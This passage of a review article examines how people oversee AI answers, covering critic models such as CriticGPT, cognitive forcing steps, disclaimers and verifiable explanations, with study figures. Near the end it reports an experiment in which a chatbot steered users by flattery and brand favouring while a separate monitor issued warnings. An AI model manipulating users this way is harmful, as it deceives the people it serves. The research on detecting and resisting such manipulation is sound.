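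Results with AI judges are a poor guide to how people will respond. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that change was not significant. AI judges did worse than people on Khan and colleagues' stories (76% against 88%), but AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs did better than people on the COVID-19 claims (78.5% against 70.1%). These results matter for training AI systems automatically, but they don't show whether a user would catch an error.

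### AI critics

A critic model looks for faults in one answer without having to defend another. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, trained at OpenAI. It reads a programming question and an AI-written program, quotes parts of the program and comments on what is wrong with them. In one case, the program is supposed to open only files inside a certain folder, but it checks only the first characters of the file's location. CriticGPT points out that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name.

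To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to put subtle bugs into AI-written code and describe them. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques like those they rated highly.

The human reviewers in the experiment reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code they reviewed. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ChatGPT without special training as a critic still both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

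Other reviewers received CriticGPT's comments in advance and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. The researchers compared their reviews on code with bugs that a person had already noticed in ordinary use:

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

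People working with CriticGPT often deleted its suggestions but less often added problems of their own, so they improved on it mostly by removing bad comments. For a given number of false alarms, people and CriticGPT together covered more real problems than CriticGPT could alone, so adding a person worked better than making the critic more selective. But people who worked with CriticGPT reported more bugs that didn't exist than people who worked without it.

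The researchers could also make CriticGPT write more or fewer comments. More comments caught more bugs but also produced more false alarms, a trade-off similar to the one involved in moving an acceptance threshold. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user rejects every answer that the critic faults.

| Critic setting | Wrong answers faulted | Right answers faulted | User's d′ | User's accuracy |
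|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many comments | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 1.53 | 66% |
| Few comments | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.53 | 84% |

The critic separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both settings. But when it makes many comments, the user would do worse than by ignoring it and accepting every answer, which gives 80%.

McAleese and colleagues' main comparisons can't show where CriticGPT falls on this scale for users, because they used code with known bugs. The comparisons measured false alarms within reviews of faulty programs, but not how often a critic leads people to reject a working program.

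Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

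CriticGPT probably did uncover errors that people had missed, but the 24% and the 6% are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out and the 6% comes from a check that did not select answers this way. Some reviewers may also have been persuaded by a mistaken critique, which the test could not detect because it had no independent record of which answers were wrong. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer did not confirm a serious problem, so a user who rejected every answer CriticGPT faulted would have discarded many that were good enough.

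Letting the first model reply to the critic would create a short debate, which might help people dismiss bugs the critic made up. McAleese and colleagues tested only a single round of criticism, which they note may be much weaker than an exchange that can explain the problem to the user.

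## Does making people think before they accept an answer help?

Debates and critics give people more to read, which is little use to someone who has already decided to accept the answer. Cognitive forcing changes what people have to do before they can see or accept the AI's answer, and it can leave the explanation unchanged. For example, people might have to give their own answer, wait half a minute or respond to a question.

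### From diagnostic pauses to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine, where missed diagnoses often happen because a doctor who knows the disease settles too early on something else or puts the findings together badly. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases in advance, whereas a forcing function is a step added at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a rule that the doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did, and tests the same approach on people who get advice from an AI.

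The case for making people think first starts from dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions quickly, using rules of thumb, and only occasionally reason slowly and carefully. Weighing every explanation takes effort, so people tend to form a general impression of how good the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow its advice. Simply including an explanation can improve that impression. On this view, rewriting explanations will achieve little as long as people have no reason to read them closely.

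An interruption gives people time to think but no new facts. A reader who has to stop and think about the vaccine headline might notice the faulty logic, but they can't work out how much freeze-drying emits just by thinking. Forcing people to think should therefore work best on errors they could find by themselves if they looked. Accepting answers out of habit is also sometimes reasonable, because if an AI is nearly always right, most interruptions will only delay a right answer.

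### Five ways to interrupt

- Answer first. People commit to an answer, then see the AI's and can change their own. This keeps the AI's suggestion from becoming the starting point for their thinking. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people made better decisions in this order.
- Wait. The advice appears after a delay. In the meantime, people may form a guess that they can test against the explanation.
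- Ask to see the advice. The AI's suggestion stays hidden until someone clicks a button. People may read an explanation more carefully if they asked for it, and advice they didn't ask for can provoke resistance when it contradicts their first idea.
- See only part of the explanation. People have to work out the rest themselves.
- Answer a question. The AI asks something that should lead people to the relevant point, and doesn't state it outright.

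One risk of answering first is that people may defend the answer they have committed to, which is consistent with the reluctance to switch that Berger and colleagues found. Answering first also doesn't reliably reduce overreliance. In the 2025 experiment on choosing exercises, people who answered first followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who only read one-sided explanations. But the two groups saw different explanations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

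### An experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, even though that one contained few. For example, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive participant could compare the list with the photograph and see that the rice was missing.

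The explanation also gave the AI's four best replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. Some participants saw this immediately, and others also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing conditions, participants got the same explanation after giving their own answer, after a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image, or only if they clicked a button. In another condition, participants had no AI help.

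The analysis covers 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person completed two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different condition in each block, and the AI was wrong about three meals per block. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing steps or between the two plain displays, so the table combines the results within each group. The rows for meals on which the AI was right are calculated from the other figures. With plain explanations, for example, accuracy in choosing the ingredient was (12 × 56% − 3 × 8%) / 9, or 72%.

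| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to a wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI right | 17% | 46% | 41% |
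| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

For meals that the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient about half the time, while people who saw its advice with a plain explanation found it one time in twelve. The forcing steps closed a little less than half of that gap (p < 0.001). They also reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestion, from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003).

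Overall accuracy did not improve, and it stayed below the AI's own 75%. This is probably because forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the meals the AI got wrong but lowered it by about five on the meals it got right (see table), and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. At these rates, forcing steps would make people less accurate at choosing the ingredient if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough because the five-point loss could be due to chance.

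Whether forcing helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones depends on the decision. For the choice of ingredient, d′, which measures this ability, was about 0.22 with plain explanations and 0.49 with forcing. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.16 for this 0.27 increase, so the evidence for better discrimination is suggestive but not conclusive. People also applied a stricter threshold for accepting suggestions with forcing.

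For the complete decision, including the replacement, people followed 30% of wrong suggestions with plain explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that was not significant. They followed 46% and 41% of the right ones. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of 0.42, so with forcing people accepted fewer suggestions but were no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A person who notices the rice still has to find the best replacement without the AI's help, and few managed to.

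The simulated mistakes also made forcing more likely to work, because participants could spot them by looking at the photograph. A person who cannot solve a physics problem has no similar way to check a wrong answer, even if they pause over it.

The ratings in this experiment give only modest support to the frequent claim that forcing steps are unpopular. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences were not significant. They found the task equally difficult with either design, and much more difficult without AI.

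Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off because participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. The designs may not have caused that correlation, since people who trust an AI more will probably follow more of its wrong suggestions whatever the interface.

### Who benefits?

Need for cognition is a personality trait, the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thought. People who score high tend to look for more information and process it more deeply. Steps that force users to think before accepting an answer could therefore help those who would have thought hard anyway and do little for everyone else.

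Buçinca and colleagues asked participants four questions from the standard questionnaire and divided them into two groups at the median score. The table shows what participants did when the AI was wrong.

| When the AI was wrong | High need: plain | High need: forcing | Low need: plain | Low need: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI to a wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
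| Right ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

They conclude that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition. Overreliance in the choice of ingredient fell significantly, and complete decisions improved significantly, only in that group. But people with a low need for cognition also got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, and by nearly as much (17 points against 21). For complete decisions, the two groups' gains differ by about six points, with a standard error of about four, so the difference could be chance. The experiment therefore suggests that the two groups benefit unequally but doesn't establish it.

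People with a high need for cognition also relied on the AI's wrong choices more than the others did, both with and without forcing. The others were not necessarily better at spotting errors. With plain explanations, both groups found the right ingredient about equally rarely, but the others more often chose a different wrong ingredient from the AI's (38% against 16%). Such a choice doesn't count as overreliance, even if it is made at random.

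People with a high need for cognition seemed to gain most from the forcing steps but liked them least. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, both significant changes. Other people's ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people who are less inclined to think hard, since they need the steps more and seem to mind them less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also names need for cognition as a trait to consider when a system chooses how to support each person.

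### Questions and partial explanations

A question can direct people to a particular weakness, whereas a pause lets them decide what to think about. In the vaccine example, an assistant could ask, "If freeze-drying produces some carbon monoxide, does it follow that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis?" The question contains the same information as the assistant's explanation but leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

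In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), people judged statements better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026).

This is better evidence of discrimination than a fall in acceptance would be, because people judged the logic of statements more accurately. But people can judge statements well with an AI's help and still fail to notice when the AI is wrong. A question helps if it points to the real flaw, and a mistaken model will ask about something else. "Since freeze-drying produces carbon monoxide, how might vaccine production affect the climate?" also invites people to think, but it assumes the doubtful step is true. People might even hold the resulting belief more firmly because they reached it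 themselves.

Partial explanations make people think by leaving something out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested them in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone got a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

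Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that complete ones reduced it more. If parts were left out to make people more careful, showing everything worked better. This is probably because a complete solution to a task like this is easy to check. People who see every link and its length only have to add up the lengths, but if they see only half the links, they first have to find the rest of the route.

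The complete explanations plausibly made people better at accepting right routes and rejecting wrong ones, because adding up the lengths correctly shows whether a route is right. It is less clear that the partial explanations helped, because they may have made some people doubt right suggestions they could no longer check.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and implied answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) measured both overreliance and underreliance. Its 400 participants each answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose tasks whose answers participants couldn't simply look up, and supplied good and bad advice at random.

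A control group saw the advice with an ordinary explanation. For the others, Bo and colleagues changed the advice in one of three ways:

- A disclaimer after the advice told people to "verify this information" because the model might not know their circumstances.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote them. The stronger colour marked those below about 37%.
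- An implied answer left the last step to the reader. On the LSAT questions, the model argued for an option without stating it. For the jars, the researchers removed the final calculation.

The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, "following" the advice means moving more than halfway towards it, and "good" advice is advice that would have improved the person's estimate if followed.

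| Advice | LSAT: right advice followed | LSAT: wrong advice followed | LSAT: d′ | LSAT: c | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

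On the LSAT questions, highlighting mainly made people more cautious. They followed wrong advice 18 points less often and right advice 14 points less often, and their ability to tell the two apart (d′) hardly changed. The implied answer also shifted people's threshold for following advice, though d′ rose somewhat. With the disclaimer, the threshold barely changed, and people followed more right advice and less wrong advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on this task.

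A disclaimer that people can ignore would be a surprising thing to outperform designs that demand more work, and the evidence that it does is weak. Bo and colleagues scored each group by dividing the share of right advice it followed by the share of wrong advice it followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, because the paper elsewhere gives p = 0.5 for two identical rates, where a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. If so, a two-sided test of the disclaimer would give about 0.08, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

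The number of relevant cases was also small. The paper's accuracy figures imply that each LSAT group had about 50 cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right, and about 120 in which the advice was wrong. The standard error is therefore about 0.2 for each d′ and about 0.3 for the 0.44 increase with the disclaimer.

Another weakness of the ratio is that it changes with the threshold even if discrimination stays the same. Someone who follows 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.7. With a stricter threshold and the same d′ of about 1, they might follow 50% and 16%, for a ratio of 3.1. A design that makes people more cautious could therefore look better than it is, though this doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, since the threshold barely moved.

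The disclaimer didn't appear to help in the jar task either, since d′ was practically the same as in the control group. People given the implied answer didn't discriminate between good and bad advice, moving more than halfway towards each in 45% of cases. Relative to their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did. Many people probably ignored the advice, good or bad, because they didn't want to do the sums.

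The highlighting has a different problem, which is that the probability of a word doesn't reliably show whether a statement is true. A language model can give a word low probability just because other words would make the same point, and it can give high probability to the words of a false statement. Participants weren't told how the system chose the highlighted words. They rated the highlighted advice lower than the control group rated its advice for helpfulness, accuracy and the confidence it gave them. The disclaimer and the implied answer lowered only the helpfulness ratings.

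None of the three changes significantly affected the accuracy of people's final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% with the model's advice. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it. People's confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected advice than after they had made the right choice (p = 0.02).

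Everyone in this experiment, including the control group, had to answer first, which is itself a way of making people think. The results therefore show what a disclaimer or an implied answer adds for someone who has already thought about the question. People who paste a question into a chatbot without thinking about it might respond differently. A disclaimer that helps on two questions may also stop working after two hundred, as people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary.

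### When forcing doesn't help

Forcing steps seem most attractive in cases like mental health crises, where the decisions are serious and a delay of half a minute is often acceptable. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, with recommendations from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the steps reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced into people's decisions, and that the steps failed particularly with people who had a low need for cognition.

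The study measured how biased people's decisions were, so its result can't be converted to a d′. But if people had become better at spotting biased recommendations, their decisions should have been less biased. The study found no sign that people had become better at this.

Bias may be especially hard to detect this way. In the meal experiment, every mistake was visible in a single photograph. But a recommendation that overstates one patient's risk can look reasonable, because the bias shows up only in comparison with how the AI treats similar patients from other groups. Thinking hard about one patient doesn't provide that comparison. Users may also share the bias, in which case more thought will give them more reasons to agree.

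Changing what the AI says may work better in such cases than making people think before they accept it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 study, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to call for medical or police help in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of advice came as a flag describing the case without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

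The flags apparently left people to decide for themselves, much like the displays Miller proposes, which give no recommendation. But if people give flags little attention, they will also resist a good AI's advice, so the result could simply mean that people relied less on AI in general.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which adding a forcing step to a warning had no detectable effect. Their 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices, such as by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversations and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. Participants who got no warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those who got warnings (p = 0.004). Those who also had to write a reply to each warning followed 63.0%,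 which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

With 30 people per group, the experiment can't show that the written replies did harm. It also can't show whether the warnings helped people tell manipulative recommendations from others, because the measure covers only manipulative ones. People may instead have become warier of everything the chatbot suggested. They rarely recognised the manipulation, and four in five never flagged a manipulative message.

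People can also learn to click through frequent interruptions. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles language models play in people's decisions, cites work suggesting that making people think before they accept an answer can lead them to defer to automation even more in some settings. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

### Questions about an AI's writing plan

A forcing step is fairly easy to design for a single suggestion, which the person only has to accept or reject. But many AI systems now produce long drafts, often with a plan of the steps they will take. A plan can look sensible and still not match what the person asked for. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people who completed writing tasks with AI.

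In one task, participants had to analyse a long set of product reviews. When they asked for help, the system produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Participants then judged whether the work was ready to use and wrote follow-up instructions.

In one version, participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan. For example, a plan to rank complaints by how often they occur assumes that the most common complaint matters most, which would be a bad assumption if three reviewers out of 500 reported that the product had caught fire. In another version, participants answered questions about what would happen if a step in the plan were different, for instance if the AI sorted the reviews by date before counting. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group answered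 none.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds of question seemed no better and possibly worse, which is a reason not to add forcing steps on the assumption that more thinking is always better. Participants' familiarity with generative AI and their general inclination to think hard affected how likely they were to change their minds about the AI's work, but their overreliance depended mainly on which questions they had to answer.

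These questions differ from the forcing steps in the meal experiment, which only made people answer first, wait or click. Ghosh and colleagues incorrectly describe that experiment as having made people consider why a suggestion might be wrong. When asked about assumptions, people know where to look, which may be why the questions helped without requiring more effort. They work only if the fault lies in an assumption, though, and a draft based on a sound plan can still contain an invented quotation.

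The fall in overreliance alone doesn't show that people became better at judging the drafts. Someone who has just listed the doubtful assumptions in a plan may be more willing to send back any draft, including a good one. Rejecting a good draft does less harm than rejecting a correct yes-or-no answer, since the person can ask for a revision and may get a better text. But revision still takes time and can introduce errors into a draft that had none.

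Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions, even though the what-if questions did less to reduce overreliance. A company that chose between them by asking its users would therefore pick the less effective version.

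## When do explanations make an answer cheaper to check?

Designs can make an answer easier to check, rather than discouraging people from accepting it without thinking, as cognitive forcing does. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. For example, people rarely use an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

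### Weighing the cost of a check

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words. As an inequality, a person checks an explanation when

c < q × (V − s).

Here c is the effort it takes to check the answer, and q is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is wrong. V is how much more a right answer is worth to them than a wrong one, and s is the effort it takes to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's. Without an explanation, people may have to solve the whole problem to check the answer. Since that also gives them the right answer, the condition becomes s < q × V.

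In an invented example, an AI names the exit from a maze and is wrong 20% of the time. The user would spend up to 200 seconds to get a right answer instead of a wrong one. An easy maze takes 8 seconds to solve and a hard one takes 90.

| Maze and display | Cost of checking | Expected benefit | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answer only | 8 seconds | 40 seconds | Yes |
| Easy, path highlighted | 5 seconds | 38 seconds | Yes |
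| Hard, answer only | 90 seconds | 40 seconds | No |
| Hard, path highlighted | 15 seconds | 22 seconds | Yes |
| Hard, path described in words | 50 seconds | 22 seconds | No |

In the easy maze, the user would check the AI's answer even without an explanation, so the highlighted path doesn't help them catch more errors. In the hard maze, the highlighted path makes checking worthwhile, but a description of the same path doesn't.

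The inequality also implies that people will check less as AI systems improve. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the expected benefit of checking the highlighted path in the hard maze falls to 5.5 seconds, which is less than the 15 seconds that checking takes.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, about as often as people did alone in pilot studies (83.5%). When the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path closely could see the mistake.

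| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340, including 170 from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted path |
| 3 | 286, including 255 from studies 1 and 2 | How visible the AI's mistake was | No overreliance with the most visible mistake |
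| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the higher bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations that saved more effort |

Study 1 used small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) and large (50 × 50) mazes. Without an explanation, overreliance was higher in the medium mazes than in the small ones. If the paper's model estimates are differences in log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the large mazes were about six times as high without the highlighted path as with it (95% interval 2.4 to 16). In medium mazes they were 2.5 times as high (0.7 to 8), and in small ones 1.2 times (0.2 to 9).

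For small mazes, the interval in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study is wide enough to include a large effect of explanations in either direction, though they take the result as confirmation that explanations make no difference there. The estimated benefit of showing the path grows with maze size, as they predicted, but the difference in log-odds between the smallest and largest mazes is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

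The highlighted path also raised people's overall accuracy in the largest mazes. The AI was right four times out of five, so more suspicion of every answer would probably have lowered accuracy. This exploratory result suggests that the path helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and did not just make them more cautious.

Study 2 replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". In medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with written directions as with the highlighted path. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. The directions and the highlighted path both describe a route to the exit, so the result suggests that the effort needed to use an explanation matters as well as its content. However, the comparison between the two displays was not randomized,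 because the researchers recruited the written-directions group separately, after study 1.

In study 3, one new display turned the path blue from the point where the AI crossed a wall. Overreliance was 0%, but only 15 people saw this display, and each faced about three wrong answers. Another 16 people saw a path that stopped at the wall. They relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but not clearly less than people who saw the ordinary highlighted path.

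The interface could color the path this way only because it had the locations of the walls. A program that can detect an illegal step could also withhold the answer or prompt the AI again, leaving the user little to check. Study 3 shows that people reject an answer when they can see it is wrong, but not how to make mistakes visible when software can't detect them.

In study 4, each participant solved some large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent each and others for 50 cents each. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the 1-cent bonus. Half of the participants saw highlighted paths, and the odds were about 12 times as high for the other half. Making answers easier to check therefore had more effect than raising the bonus fifty-fold.

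Study 5 measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only the AI's suggestion, and one that paid less, by an amount that varied, but included an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more for highlighted paths than for written directions. This fits the cost-benefit account, but the study did not measure whether people used the explanations to catch errors.

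The researchers had first tried to test similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia text. They made the task harder by showing five paragraphs instead of one, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The effects did not appear large, so they stopped with far fewer participants than planned and did not report the results. They suggest that five paragraphs were still easy to skim, which is plausible. But the reported evidence comes from a task chosen because its difficulty was easy to vary, with explanations that always exposed the AI's mistakes.

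### Which answers can a reader verify?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze, where finding a path can require a long search but checking one only requires following it. Some mathematical problems are similar. It can take a very long time to find a way to color the points of a network with three colors so that no connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed coloring by looking at each connection once.

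On this view, an explanation doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer. If an AI finds the exit of a maze by some obscure calculation and then draws a valid path, a user can verify the answer from the path alone, but couldn't verify it from a faithful list of the weights inside a large model.

Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that in five, the explanations let people verify the answer. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation had the same benefit.

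This perfect split is less convincing than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged verifiability themselves when the results were already known. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They count the one-turn debates by Parrish and colleagues as unverifiable, even though the judges could search the story and selected passages helped them. The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues may be an exception to the theory, because evidence about all three price ranges improved people's decisions even though it could not prove which range was right.

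An explanation can also make an answer easier to check without fully verifying it. Fok and Weld expect that showing even 90% of the path through a maze would reduce the work of checking enough to help. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, the path to one exit doesn't show whether another is closer, so they predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

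An AI could also draw a path through a wall and still name the right exit, much as the flawed reasoning about Miami led to a correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues' simulated AI never did this, so people were always right to reject an answer if its path went through a wall. With a real system, rejecting every such answer would sometimes mean rejecting a correct one.

The theory fits calculations and code fairly well. A reader can redo each step of a calculation, and running a program can show that it fails. But the reader also needs to know what a correct solution requires. If an AI answers a question about profit by correctly adding up revenue, checking the addition will not reveal the mistake.

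An explanation of a forecast that a defendant will reoffend could expose a mistake about the person's record, but it could not verify the forecast. The explanation might cite the defendant's age and past arrests, which a judge could confirm in the file. Even if those facts are correct, the forecast could be wrong, because the outcome also depends on things that nobody can know at the time.

When an AI diagnoses disease from an image, highlighting part of the image can help a doctor catch some wrong diagnoses, but often can't confirm correct ones. If the AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. If it highlights a spot inside the lung, the doctor still has to decide whether the spot is cancer.

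### Ways to make checking easier

Long answers take a lot of work to check because they contain many claims. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36%. Splitting the answer into separate claims lets people check the ones that matter and keep the rest. In the evaluation of *U-Lens* (2026), an interface for long chatbot answers, participants had to spend five "verification credits" on content they considered important to check. They chose an action for each item and recorded a judgement with their reasons.

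When readers can check only a few claims, it matters a lot which ones they choose. If one of an answer's 20 claims is wrong, checking five at random will find it a quarter of the time. A display that marks doubtful claims can improve on this if the marked claims are more likely to be wrong. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting improbable words and found that it had little effect on people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

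Another method is to show which steps depend on which. If the third step of a calculation is wrong, every later step that uses its result is in doubt, but the others may be fine. A diagram with arrows between the steps lets people see which ones are in doubt without rereading the whole text.

The display can link each figure taken from a spreadsheet to its source cells. Suppose an AI reports that sales grew by 12%, and the link leads to cells containing 250 and 280. The reader can confirm the arithmetic in seconds and see which rows the AI used. But the link shows only where the numbers came from, so the reader still has to notice if the AI chose the wrong region or year.

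People can run code on examples instead of reading it to work out what it will do. A live programming editor shows the program's intermediate values as it runs. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) studies how one such editor, Leap, affects reliance on AI-written code. In one task, two of the AI's five suggestions were correct, and in another, none were. The researchers compared whether participants thought they had succeeded with whether their final code was correct.

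Examples test only the situations someone thought to try. The program whose folder check CriticGPT criticized would work on ordinary files and fail only if another folder had a similar name. A user who ran it on three files from the right folder might trust the faulty program more than someone who had not run it.

AI can also speed up writing code without making people better at checking it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reports an experiment with 20 people who knew SQL, a language for database queries. Those whose queries were written by AI took 31% less time than those who wrote their own. Their accuracy was 18 points lower, though the sample is too small to show whether this was chance. The paper compares this with an earlier study in which everyone started from an AI-written query. In that study, special tools for repairing the query gave no significant overall gain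 in speed or accuracy over editing it directly. Together, the studies suggest that people save time because the AI writes the query, but they still have to find its mistakes.

### Interactive displays of reasoning

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether people find more errors when they can move through a model's reasoning step by step. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, who each reviewed ten solutions to school-level math problems. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

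One group read ordinary text. The other three saw the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, with a matching color for each quantity. One of these displays showed the text one step at a time, another showed the solution as simple program-like lines, and the third showed it as a graph with arrows between the quantities.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
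|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

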